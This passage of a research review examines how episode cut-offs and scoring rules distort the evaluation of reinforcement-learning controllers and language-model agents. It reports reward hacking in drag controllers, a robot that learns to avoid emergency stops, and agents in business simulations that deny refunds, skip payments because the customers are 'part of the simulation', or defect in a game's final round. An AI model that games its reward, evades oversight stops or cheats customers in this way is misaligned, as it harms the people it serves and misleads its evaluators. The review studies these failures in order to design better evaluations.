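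A very long run would not help rank the controllers, however. Turbulence in this small domain is temporary even without control, so every flow eventually becomes laminar and all the controllers have the same long-run average drag. In the terms used earlier, they have the same gain and differ only in bias. The agent's only advantage is that it reaches laminar flow sooner. A simulation without noise leaves out the disturbances that would keep restarting turbulence in a real machine, where a controller that ends it quickly would also have lower long-run average drag.

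### From a small domain to a larger one

None of these studies reports that a learned policy made the flow laminar in a large channel. When Sonoda and colleagues moved their policies to a channel with about 12 times the wall area, the flow no longer became laminar. R18 and T18, the two policies that had made the small channel laminar, reduced drag the least of the four policies, by 31% and 27%. The other two each reduced it by 35%, and opposition control reduced it by 23%. Someone who picked the best policy from the long run in the small channel would therefore have chosen one of the two that did worse in the large one.

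The figure for R18 is uncertain. Sonoda's group give 31% where they compare the four networks, but 27% where they compare different penalties on control. The first comparison seems to use the policy from the best training episode and the second the policy from the last one, which may explain the difference. With either figure, R18 ranks above opposition control and below the two leading policies.

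The order may have reversed by chance. With a single starting state, the two policies that produced laminar flow may have benefited from a favourable fluctuation. They may instead have learned something that works only in a small domain, but four policies are too few to decide between these explanations.

Laminar flow is harder to reach in a large channel than in a minimal one because many patches of turbulence have to die out instead of one, and any patch that survives can spread into the calm areas. If a large channel behaved like 12 independent small ones, each with an 84% chance of becoming laminar within the test, the chance that all 12 would do so would be only 12%, even before accounting for turbulence spreading again. The double-streak strategy of Linot's group could face the same difficulty, because it exploits a domain with room for only about one slow streak.

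A large channel also guards better against temporary gains. It contains many patches of turbulence at different stages, so the average over the whole wall depends much less on a single calm spell. Averaging over space therefore partly substitutes for averaging over time. The policies that Sonoda's and Guastoni's groups tested still cut drag by about 30% in large channels, so most of the reduction was probably lasting rather than the result of exploiting one lucky interval.

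Beneitez and colleagues trained agents on four rewards and found that scores in a small channel can hide large differences. One reward was for reducing drag directly. Two were for weakening structures that textbooks associate with turbulence, namely streaks and bursts of fluid that move towards or away from the wall. The fourth was for weakening the parts of the flow that were most important for a neural network's predictions of the flow's next state.

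| Reward for reducing | Drag reduction, small channel | Drag reduction, large channel |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | 36.5% | 31.9% |
| Bursts | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| Streaks | 34.4% | 20.9% |
| Parts most important for prediction | 37.4% | 33.7% |

The gap between the best and worst agents grew from 3 percentage points in the small channel to almost 13 in the large one. In flow over a flat plate, the agent trained to reduce drag directly reduced it by only about 8%, compared with about 15% for opposition control. The agent with the prediction-based reward still reduced drag by 32%.

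An agent can reduce drag more when its reward is for something else. Beneitez and colleagues point out that each agent sees only a small part of the flow, and they regard the prediction-based reward as a form of reward shaping, which means adding guidance to make a goal easier to learn. The horizon may also play a role. Current drag is a poor predictor of drag several hundred time units later, whereas the parts of the flow that determine its next state are more closely related to whether the turbulence will continue. Rewarding agents for weakening those parts could partly make up for a short planning horizon. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the prediction-based reward's advantage in the large channel was under 2 percentage points.

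### When the energy accounts are wrong

A drag score can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to the horizon. *Drag reduction or reward hacking?* (Cavallazzi, Pérez-Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026) describes two controllers that achieved large drag reductions while increasing the total energy lost to friction inside the fluid. The reward depended on the pressure gradient, which pushes the fluid along the channel. The agents lowered this gradient by using blowing and suction to pump power into the flow through the wall.

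This is reward hacking through a faulty formula, so a longer run would presumably not have exposed it. Cavallazzi and colleagues fixed the formula by scoring the true power at the wall.

They also corrected two faults in the learning method. First, the step that keeps the total amount of fluid in the channel constant mixed together the outputs of the agents along the wall, so no agent could learn which of its own actions had helped. Second, the policy had no memory, so it could not follow the slow cycle in which turbulence near the wall renews itself. They gave it a memory and a wider view of the flow. The corrected controller reduced drag by 17%, which they call a conservative figure.

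That is well below the roughly 30% in the other channel experiments, but the figures are not directly comparable because most of the others leave out the power used for control. Guastoni's group did not account for this power in its policies. Beneitez and colleagues did calculate it, and subtracting it reduced the saving of the agent trained on drag from 31.9% to 25.9%. The agent with the prediction-based reward used about half as much power and had a net saving of 30.6%. When Sonoda's group added a penalty for strong blowing and suction to the reward, the drag reduction in the large channel fell from 27% to 23% with a light penalty, and to 7% and 14% with two heavier ones.

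## Experiments on time limits in simpler simulated tasks

Turbulence takes a lot of computation to simulate, so researchers have varied the time limit more freely in small tasks. An early example of a short test inflating a score comes from simulated evolution. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. The program measured each creature's average speed over the ground during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, and the fastest reproduced. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

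Suppose a tower moves 5 metres by falling over. Its average speed over a ten-second test is 0.5 metres per second, which beats a creature that crawls steadily at 0.3. The tower can fall only once, so the crawler takes the lead after about 17 seconds. In the terms used earlier, the tower has a gain of zero and a large bias in its starting state. A longer test would not have reliably fixed this, because evolution shapes the body as well as the behaviour, and a tower that falls twice as far can offset a test twice as long.

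Before scoring began, Sims ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so a tall creature had already fallen over. This works for a test of any length because it removes the energy stored in the creature's height. In water, where a creature could coast on a single push, Sims gave more weight to speeds near the end of the test. By then the water has slowed a coasting creature, but the same weighting would favour one that saved a burst of speed for the end.

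Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most successful creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures did almost ten times better on this measure. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot into the air. Both strategies resemble the falling runners, but they exploited the scoring formula and are not episode horizon artifacts, because a tower stays tall and a recorded maximum cannot drop when the run gets longer.

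### A grid with two goals

Pardo and colleagues isolated the effect of the time limit in a task small enough to work out by hand. An agent moves around a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying still gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and stops after three steps, or earlier if the agent reaches either of these corners.

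The standard agent treats the time limit as a real ending and has no clock. When it moves on the third step, it learns only from the immediate cost. When it makes the same move earlier, it also counts the estimated value of the next cell. The two kinds of update conflict, and the estimate settles at their average. For a cell that is not next to a goal, two thirds of the updates look ahead and one third do not, so the value becomes

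$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\Big(-1 + \gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\Big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma \max_{s'} v(s').$$

The mistake therefore acts as extra discounting. The agent's discount factor is set to 0.99, but it behaves as if it were 0.66, which cuts its planning horizon from about 100 steps to 3. It values a cell next to the large reward at 49, a cell two moves away at 31, and a cell three moves away at 20. The agent always heads for the nearest goal. If the time limit is real, it wastes moves on goals that it cannot reach in time. If the task continues past the limit, it takes a reward of 20 even when a reward of 50 is only a few moves further away.

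For tasks that truly end, the remedy is to make the agent time-aware by letting it observe the time left. It then learns a separate value for each remaining time. After a step with reward *r* to a new state *s*′, it moves its estimate towards

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the time limit} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On the grid, this agent goes to the nearest goal if it has enough time and otherwise stays put.

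For tasks that continue, the remedy is bootstrapping at the time limit. The agent needs no clock, and its target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at real endings only} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.} \end{cases}$$

This agent heads for the reward of 50. A cell five moves away from that reward is still worth about 43, more than twice as much as a cell next to the small reward. A three-step episode is too short for a five-move walk, so the agent has to learn the route over several episodes. In one episode it learns the value of a cell next to the goal, and in another it learns that a different cell leads to that one.

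### Hopper, Walker and the cube

The same group tested time-awareness on 19 simulated control tasks, mostly robots, and found large improvements on several. Agents without a clock often learned well at first and then levelled off. As they improved, they reached the time limit more often, and they could not predict when it would cut off all later reward. This loss is larger without discounting, and in that setting agents without a clock often got drastically worse.

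A time-aware agent can also change how much risk it takes. In one of the group's tasks, a car is stuck behind a queue. Waiting has a 50% chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so but a 10% chance of causing a crash that ends the episode. Suppose that the car is one place from the exit and that in the remaining 10% of cases it stays where it is. With one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, waiting first gives a 90% chance of getting out, while overtaking first gives 88%. The best policy therefore overtakes only on the last step.

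For continuing tasks, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and the two-legged Walker robot on 300-step episodes and tested them on runs of up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped at the time limit did much better than standard agents, even those trained on 1,000-step episodes. Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, even from 200-step episodes lasting about a second and a half.

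The million-step runs are better evidence of lasting performance than the comparison between agents, which used a discounted score. At a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 300 carries only 5% of the weight, so most of the measured advantage must have come from the first 300 steps. Bootstrapping therefore made the robots better at hopping as well as preventing later falls. Extra discounting seems too weak to explain this, since by the same calculation as for the grid, a 300-step limit would shorten a planning horizon of 100 steps only to about 75. A likelier cause is that a standard agent treats the time limit like a fall, which really does end the task. It is trained as if no reward could follow either one, so it learns to value a successful run partly as if it had failed.

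In a third task, the agent controls a ball that pushes a cube to a target. Each time the cube reaches the target, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the target moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

Bootstrapping at the time limit has since become routine, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience. It still requires careful coding because, as Zehnder (2026) points out in *rl-triton*, the next state in the agent's memory after a cut-off belongs to a new episode, so the program has to supply the value of the state the old episode actually reached.

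Time limits can also make a slow but competent policy look worse than it is. When a robot runs out of time while handling an object, an evaluator may assume that it would never have succeeded. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls this error truncation bias.

### Where bootstrapping fails

The agent learns to estimate future reward only from states it has visited during episodes. Events that always happen after an episode ends therefore never appear in the recorded steps.

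Drag controllers A and B from the first section show how badly this can go. A earns 0.25 per time unit throughout the 600-unit episode, while B earns 0.10 for the first 400 units and 0.70 for the last 200, when the flow is calm. Suppose the calm flow looks the same to the agent from start to finish. Every recorded step in it earns 0.70 and leads to more calm flow, so the agent's estimate of its value settles at what it would be if the calm lasted forever, which is 700 with a discount factor of 0.999.

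| Controller | Discounted reward within the episode | With the estimate at the cut-off added | Actual value of an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 250 | 250 |
| B | 118 | 502 | 173 |

Without bootstrapping, B wrongly appears to be worth slightly more than A. Bootstrapping corrects one error but enlarges this one, so that B appears to be worth twice as much as A, though it is actually worth about a third less.

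The example depends on the calm spell always outlasting the episode. If the spell ended at random after 200 units on average, as the lifetime law suggests for many chaotic states, about 63% of episodes that left 200 units for it would include a collapse, and the agent could learn roughly the right value. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable predictions. They recommend varying the starting states so that the agent can explore parts of the task it would not reach from a fixed start. For example, some episodes could start in the middle of a calm spell. Sonoda's group also bootstrapped at the cut-off when training their turbulence agent, but they did not vary its starting states.

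Another option is to keep the simulation running and use real rewards in place of the estimate. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this, and stops once the rewards still to come can no longer matter much. If no reward exceeds *r*_max, then after *n* extra steps the missing part is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Reducing the remainder to 1% of its initial size takes about 460 extra steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. The second figure is nearly eight times the length of the example episode, so this option takes much more computation for agents that look far ahead. Average-reward learning has no discount factor to shrink the remainder, so the formula does not give a number of extra steps after which to stop.

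### Endings that reveal the reward

In many tasks, the length of an episode depends on what the agent does. CartPole ends when the pole balanced on a cart falls, and MountainCar ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. These endings speed up training, but they reveal what the designer wants.

This matters most for algorithms that infer the reward from human demonstrations or feedback. The documentation of imitation, a software library of such algorithms, warns that an algorithm can solve either task by learning only "a single bit", the sign of the reward. An agent will keep the pole up for as long as possible if the algorithm infers a small positive reward for every step, and will hurry to the top of the hill if it infers a negative one. The documentation cites a result in which GAIL, an algorithm that normally learns by imitating an expert, reached a third of the expert's performance without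 seeing any demonstrations.

The library therefore recommends episodes of fixed length, and by default three of its algorithms do not train on episodes of varying length. Fixing the length stops it from leaking information, but the cut-off is still arbitrary, so the designer still has to choose between giving the agent a clock and bootstrapping at the cut-off.

The way an episode ends can influence what an agent learns more than the reward does, even when nobody intends the ending as a signal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a robot improves an existing policy while an expert watches and can press an emergency stop. In one test, the researchers set the new reward to zero throughout but treated each stop as a real ending. The robot still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success at the task collapsed. The training objective also included terms that favoured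 the robot's original behaviour, and an early ending forfeited all the later ones. The researchers solved this by treating a stop as a cut-off and bootstrapping from the next state. The result lends some support to the earlier concern about the experiments by Beneitez's group, in which episodes ended once drag had fallen by more than 55%.

### Stores that run down

The end effect is easy to see in a simulated warehouse or battery, because the remaining stock or charge can be measured. *OR-Gym* (2020), a library of business planning problems, includes an agent that manages a supply chain's stock over 30-day episodes. Towards the end, the agent let the stock run down, since storage costs money and goods that arrived late could not be sold in time. Planning methods that took account of the 30-day limit did the same. Simple rules that kept topping up the stock made less profit. Running down the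 stock is the right choice if the business closes on day 30, but a business that stays open would start day 31 short of goods.

The same problem occurs in battery control. *Reinforcement learning based demand charge minimization using energy storage* (2024) trains its agents on single days that start with an empty battery. The best plan for one day's bill is to end the day with the battery empty. The paper warns that this can be wasteful over several days, because the agent may sell energy in the evening and buy it back at a higher price the next morning.

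The energy gained from a battery's starting charge can be large enough to affect a comparison. Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, simulated home batteries in Texas. They trained agents on two-week episodes and scored them over windows of up to two weeks, resetting the batteries to 90% charge at the start of each. A 39.2 kWh battery that ran down to its 5% minimum would deliver about 32 kWh of free energy per window, worth about $25 a year per home at three cents per kWh. The paper's main comparison found a difference of $10.20 a year between a reserve that rises with the risk of a power cut and a fixed 20% reserve. Both rules hold some charge in reserve, so neither could collect the full $25, but an uncorrected score would still have been hard to trust.

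Vemula and Gajula did correct for this, by deducting three cents for each deliverable kWh missing from the battery at the end. The deduction may be too small. A home that uses its battery avoids both the wholesale price and a five-cent delivery charge, so when the wholesale price is three cents, each kWh used just before the end saves eight cents and incurs a deduction of only three. Vemula and Gajula say only that the correction limits such gains, and they warn that repeatedly starting two-week episodes may still encourage different behaviour than continuous operation would.

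In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) measured how much profit an optimizer loses when its horizon is too short. They gave a receding-horizon controller Danish electricity prices in advance, and it replanned every 24 hours. Each plan assigned no value to energy left at its end, so selling that energy was worthwhile at any positive price. They also tried a one-day plan that had to end with as much energy as it started with. The table shows the profit over three months, in euros.

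| Store | One-day plan, fixed end level | Two-day plan | Five-day plan | Long enough plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 35.11 | 40.82 | 40.85 | 40.85 |
| Fast, inefficient | 10.58 | 16.99 | 18.01 | 18.04 |
| Slow | 37.80 | 53.36 | 59.08 | 59.23 |
| Slow, leaky | −10.86 | 20.79 | 40.69 | 40.76 |

A two-day plan was almost perfect for a store that fills or empties in about half a day, but it lost half the profit for a slow store that leaks. Fixing the end level prevents a final sell-off, but the one-day plan that did this performed worse in every case and turned the leaky store's profit into a loss. It held that store around half full, while the best strategy kept it nearly empty. It was also shorter than the other plans, so the end level was not the only difference. *Optimal Operation of a Building with Electricity-Heat Networks and Seasonal Storage* (2024) makes a fairer comparison because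 all its plans cover 42 days. Making the store end at its starting level cost 11.4% more than the best plan for the whole year, while a better choice of end level cost only 0.9% more.

Prat and colleagues also found an exact test of whether a plan is long enough. The controller plans twice, once with the store as empty as possible at the end and once with it as full as possible. If both plans can leave the same amount of energy in the store after the first day, nothing beyond the horizon can improve the first day's decisions. By this test, some plans had to cover 410 hours (about 17 days), and for some price patterns no finite plan is long enough.

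A planner can also use a form of bootstrapping. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) first solves the problem with no value for leftover energy, then solves it again using the first solution's values as a terminal reward. In an informal trial, this stopped the controller from emptying the battery at the end.

In small tasks, a researcher can change the horizon, or how the agent treats it, and keep everything else the same. Pardo's group even used the same ten random seeds for each pair of agents, so the time limit is clearly the cause of the differences on Hopper and the grid. These examples don't show how often the same thing happens in complex systems, because Lehman and colleagues picked their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, and Pardo's group designed several of its tasks to expose the fault. Hopper is also an easy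 test of bootstrapping because it repeats much the same movement with every hop, so a second and a half of training can cover most of what it will meet in two hours. A 600-unit episode, however, may contain no sign of how a slow turbulent flow will behave later.

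## Evidence from long-running language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to repeatedly choose an action, such as editing a file or sending an email, and read the result. Its episode ends when it declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or simulated days. An automatic check then scores what the agent leaves behind, such as a program, a set of accounts or a bank balance. The score leaves out any problems that appear later. Code can pass today's tests but make the next change harder. A month's books can balance because of a wrong entry that causes trouble the month after. A shop can raise its profit for a while by letting its stock run low or losing its customers' trust.

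If a good score does not last, the agent may have used a transient exploit, an action that raises the score only because scoring stops. Alternatively, the agent's errors may have built up over time, and the check came before they had done much damage. Or the check may not have covered the whole goal, so the work was already worse than it looked when it was scored.

Experiments can separate these explanations. If an agent exploits the cut-off, moving or hiding it should change what the agent does. If errors build up, the agent should do better when it starts each stage from someone else's correct work. If the check is incomplete, a closer inspection at the same point should find the fault. Most studies so far include only one of these tests, which usually leaves more than one explanation open.

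### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much an automatic check can miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent tries to fix a real problem in an open-source program and succeeds if its fix passes a set of tests. Four maintainers of three such programs reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to the code), most of which had passed the tests, and some of the original human patches, without knowing which were which.

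The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had adopted all of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The acceptance rate, averaged over five models, was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

Nobody used or changed the patches between the tests and the review, so the gap comes from problems that were already there when the tests ran. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, which is partly a forecast that the code will be harder to work with later. METR did not follow any patches to see whether such forecasts came true. It also cautions that each agent had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments, and that the newest model it tested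 dated from 2025. OpenAI warns that tests written to validate one specific change can also be too strict and reject other valid solutions, though in METR's sample the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own code to see what happens later. It has 36 programming problems with three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. At every stage, the agent receives a new specification and the code from the previous stage, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python code. The next stage adds support for JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version then has a lot to rewrite.

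None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. Each stage includes the tests from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later stage. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the new tests at each stage, the figure rose to 28.1%. So in almost half of the stages where GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests, it failed at least one test from an earlier stage.

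Across all models, the share of stages that passed the most basic new tests fell from 65% at the start of a problem to 36% at the end. The agents' earlier code may have caused this drop, but later specifications may also be harder. No agent started a late stage from clean code, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

*SWE-Milestone* (2026), first released as EvoClaw, compares an agent that keeps its own code throughout a series of changes to a real project with one that starts each change from the project's official code. Any difference between the two on the same changes must come from what the agent did earlier. *Agentic Software* (2026) quotes the main result as a drop from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% in continuous work. This is probably the best evidence that errors build up, although it does not show why the agent made them.

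#### Does untidy code cause the failures?

Orlanski's group also measured how tidy the code was. One measure, erosion, starts from the number of independent paths through each function, called its cyclomatic complexity (CC). Each function then gets a weight,

$$\text{mass} = \text{CC} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}},$$

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. It is high when an agent keeps adding special cases to a few large functions. In one solution by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

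Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the histories of 473 human-written Python projects. It averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human projects. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agents' programs were new and small while many of the human projects were mature. But the agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step.

In another test, the agents received a prompt listing bad habits to avoid. GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, so it could write much tidier code than it did by default. Its strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the average fall across the three models tested was 2.4 percentage points. Tidier code therefore did not help agents pass later stages, at least within eight stages, and erosion may result from their difficulties more than it causes them.

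This design cannot fully rule out that agents exploit the cut-off. An agent that sees only the current specification cannot tell which stage is the last, so it cannot save its shortcuts for the end. But it might treat every stage as the last, perhaps because in training it was rewarded for passing tests and each episode ended there. Its results would look much the same as those of an agent that tries to plan ahead but does it badly.

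#### Giving later rounds more weight

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the passage of time part of the score. Each task gives the agents an old version of a real project and has them work towards a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 recorded changes newer. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds. The first release had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a later one with 226.

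After round *i*, the code *c_i* gets a mark *a*(*c_i*), which is 1 if it passes as many tests as the newer version, 0 if there is no progress, and −1 if the agents have broken everything that worked at the start. The final score is a weighted average over *N* rounds:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\gamma\,a(c_1) + \gamma^2 a(c_2) + \dots + \gamma^N a(c_N)}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}.$$

Here γ is at least 1, so later rounds count for more, which is the reverse of discounting. With γ = 1.2, for example, the last five of 20 rounds carry 61% of the weight.

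When Chen and colleagues raised γ from below 1 to above it, the ranking of 20 models changed. Models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell, those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose, and Claude models hardly moved. Chen and colleagues suggest that some companies train their models for quick gains and others for code that is easy to maintain. That may be right, but a model that starts slowly would also rise, even if its code were no easier to maintain. All the rounds also aim at one fixed set of tests, whereas developers on a real project usually don't know what they will have to add next. And since no round follows the last one, nothing tests whether the final code is easy to change.

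The same study gives some support to the incomplete-check explanation. On tasks the agents solved, code from 15 of the 20 models followed formatting conventions better than the human code, but code from all 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

### Accounts and shops

The research team Penrose Labs tested whether models could close a real software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' after the first month, but the models did worse as the year went on. A one-month test would have made them look nearly ready for the job. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so accumulated errors are the obvious explanation for the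 decline. Confirming this would require giving the models correct opening balances late in the year and seeing whether their accuracy recovered.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a longer job with simpler steps. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods, restock the machine and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but its worst run sold nothing and ended at $476.

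The horizon was a limit of 2,000 messages rather than a number of days, so an agent that did more each day got through fewer days. This affects the ranking. OpenAI's o3-mini finished with $907 on average, ahead of the one human participant, who had $844 after five hours of work. But the human covered only 67 simulated days and was still selling at the end. Dividing the averages suggests o3-mini's runs lasted about 107 days, so it gained roughly $3.80 a day, compared with the human's $5.10.

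Most of the failures look like accumulated errors. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if an order had arrived when it had not. It could not restock the machine, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee was still being charged to its account. The agents rarely recovered from such episodes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting alone does not explain the failures.

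Models have improved since then. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 in a later, competitive version lasting a simulated year. But *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a final balance gives little indication of why an agent did well or badly.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) therefore also examined what agents did during their runs. The agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days and could act every 12 hours. The simulation used demand histories for 98,843 real products. Eight models completed 48 runs, using either a simple framework or one that added tools for memory and planning. The best combination of model and framework finished with about 59,000 yuan on average, or 27% of what three people with no online selling experience achieved.

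Many agents acted less often as a run went on. Qwen3.7-Max, the best model in the richer framework, acted in 62% of its 12-hour windows early on but only 37% by the last quarter. Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 of one run that its shop could not recover, and then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 windows. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three because it wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the others. Both agents held their mistaken beliefs for months, and neither belief depended on the end of the year being near. But in every run the season, the shop's size and the agent's accumulated notes changed together, so Shi and colleagues could not measure how much each contributed.

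#### Unpaid refunds

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and, unlike the original test, includes dishonest suppliers and customers who ask for refunds. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals, partly by avoiding refunds. Claude World quotes the model's review of the year, which listed "refund avoidance" among its successes because it had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year".

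The model avoided refunds over the whole year, and unless the simulated customers react by buying less, the practice would be just as profitable over ten years. In that case the problem is that the final balance doesn't count the customers who were owed refunds, rather than that the run ends before lost trust reduces sales. A longer run would expose the practice only if the simulation included lost sales or complaints.

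An agent's stated reasons can help here, although they are not always reliable. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind these tests, quotes Claude Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". That argument did not rely on the approaching end of the year.

### What the leftovers are worth

In the fishery example, the fleet over-fished at the end because the objective gave no value to the remaining fish. Designers of simulated businesses must also decide how to value what is left at the end, such as unsold goods and unfinished orders. The original Vending-Bench counts unsold stock at its purchase price, but its successor's main score is the money balance alone, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Business Arena* (2026) values leftover stock at a discount. *E-Commerce Bench*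 (2026) runs a final round of accounting after the last day, and so does MerchantBench, where the shops hold no stock. The last column of the table is inferred from these rules, not measured.

| Simulation | What counts at the end | Likely incentive in the last days |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Cash, plus unsold stock at its purchase price | No need to sell off stock, and goods that nobody wants still count in full |
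| Vending-Bench 2 | Money balance only | Stop ordering and sell what is left |
| *Business Arena* | Leftover stock at a discounted value | Sell off some stock |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | Held payments, after returns; unshipped orders earn nothing | Little to gain from late sales that customers will return |
| MerchantBench | Cash, deposit and money owed, after open orders are complete | Late refunds and fines still count, but a damaged reputation doesn't |

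The most successful run in the original Vending-Bench illustrates the first row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage. Backlund and Petersson saw this as a sign of mismanagement, but it didn't lower the agent's score as long as the goods kept their purchase value. Similarly, a terminal reward that is too high leads the fleet in the fishery to let the stock build up at the end.

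MerchantBench has a narrower loophole. Bad outcomes lower a shop's rating, which reduces demand for all of its products. Near the end of an episode, an agent could switch to popular but unreliable products, pay the fines, and finish before demand falls. That would be a true transient exploit, but Shi and colleagues describe other kinds of failure.

Another way to remove the end effect is to leave the cost of investment out of the reward. *BAGEN* (2026), a test of whether agents are aware of their budgets, includes a simulated manufacturer whose goods bring in revenue four to six steps after it makes them. An episode lasts 11 steps by default, so the last four production decisions earn nothing before it ends. If production costs counted against the reward, the best plan would be to stop producing with four steps to go. Instead, these costs affect only the firm's cash, so an agent with enough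 money loses nothing by carrying on, but the reward no longer measures profit. *BAGEN* explains that counting the costs would have made the task almost entirely short-sighted.

### Behaviour near a known end

The clearest end effect in language models comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one of the games that Affonso (2026) had 25 models play in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt included the full history and the total number of rounds, which was ten.

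Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and still more than 54% in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round. Affonso cites a cooperation rate of 10–20% for people in the final round.

Suppose the opponent copies the player's previous move. Ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points, while nine rounds of cooperation and a final defection earn 32. If the game went on and the player kept defecting, the two strategies would be tied after 11 rounds, and the defector would be behind from then on. The defector gains 7% only because scoring stops at round ten.

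Of the three explanations, only the cut-off fits Gemini's sudden change. The game is too short and simple for errors to build up, and the points measure everything the rules ask for. Defecting at the end is correct play if the game really ends there, just as the late jump is correct in the Last Moment problem. It becomes a fault if a company uses the ten-round score to choose an agent that will deal with the same supplier year after year.

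Agents on longer tasks often have no such clock, or make little use of their budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to either 30 or 100 tool calls for finding information. The model made about 14 searches on average under both limits, and its accuracy barely changed. Telling the agent how much of its budget remained improved its results. But a budget counter also shows the agent how close the cut-off is, so adding one to improve performance may also enable the agent to exploit the cut-off.

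Evidence from the business simulations is thin. On day 282, one MerchantBench agent came to believe that the year would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its shop, although 83 days remained, and noticed the mistake only after day 285 had passed. This was an accidental experiment on the horizon, because only the agent's belief about when scoring would stop had changed, and that was enough for it to stop investing. But it was a single run, and not adding products three days before a real end would have been sensible.

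Other agents show no common pattern. In the richer framework, GPT-5.6 Sol was active in nearly every window until February, then in about 80% of windows during the last two months. Kimi K2.6 became more active in those two months. In the simple framework, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active to the end.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. Andon Labs treats this as bad management, and the model earned much less than its predecessors. The model also kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan", which together with the empty machine might suggest a deliberate sell-off. Testing this would require comparing stock levels in the last weeks with those earlier in the year.

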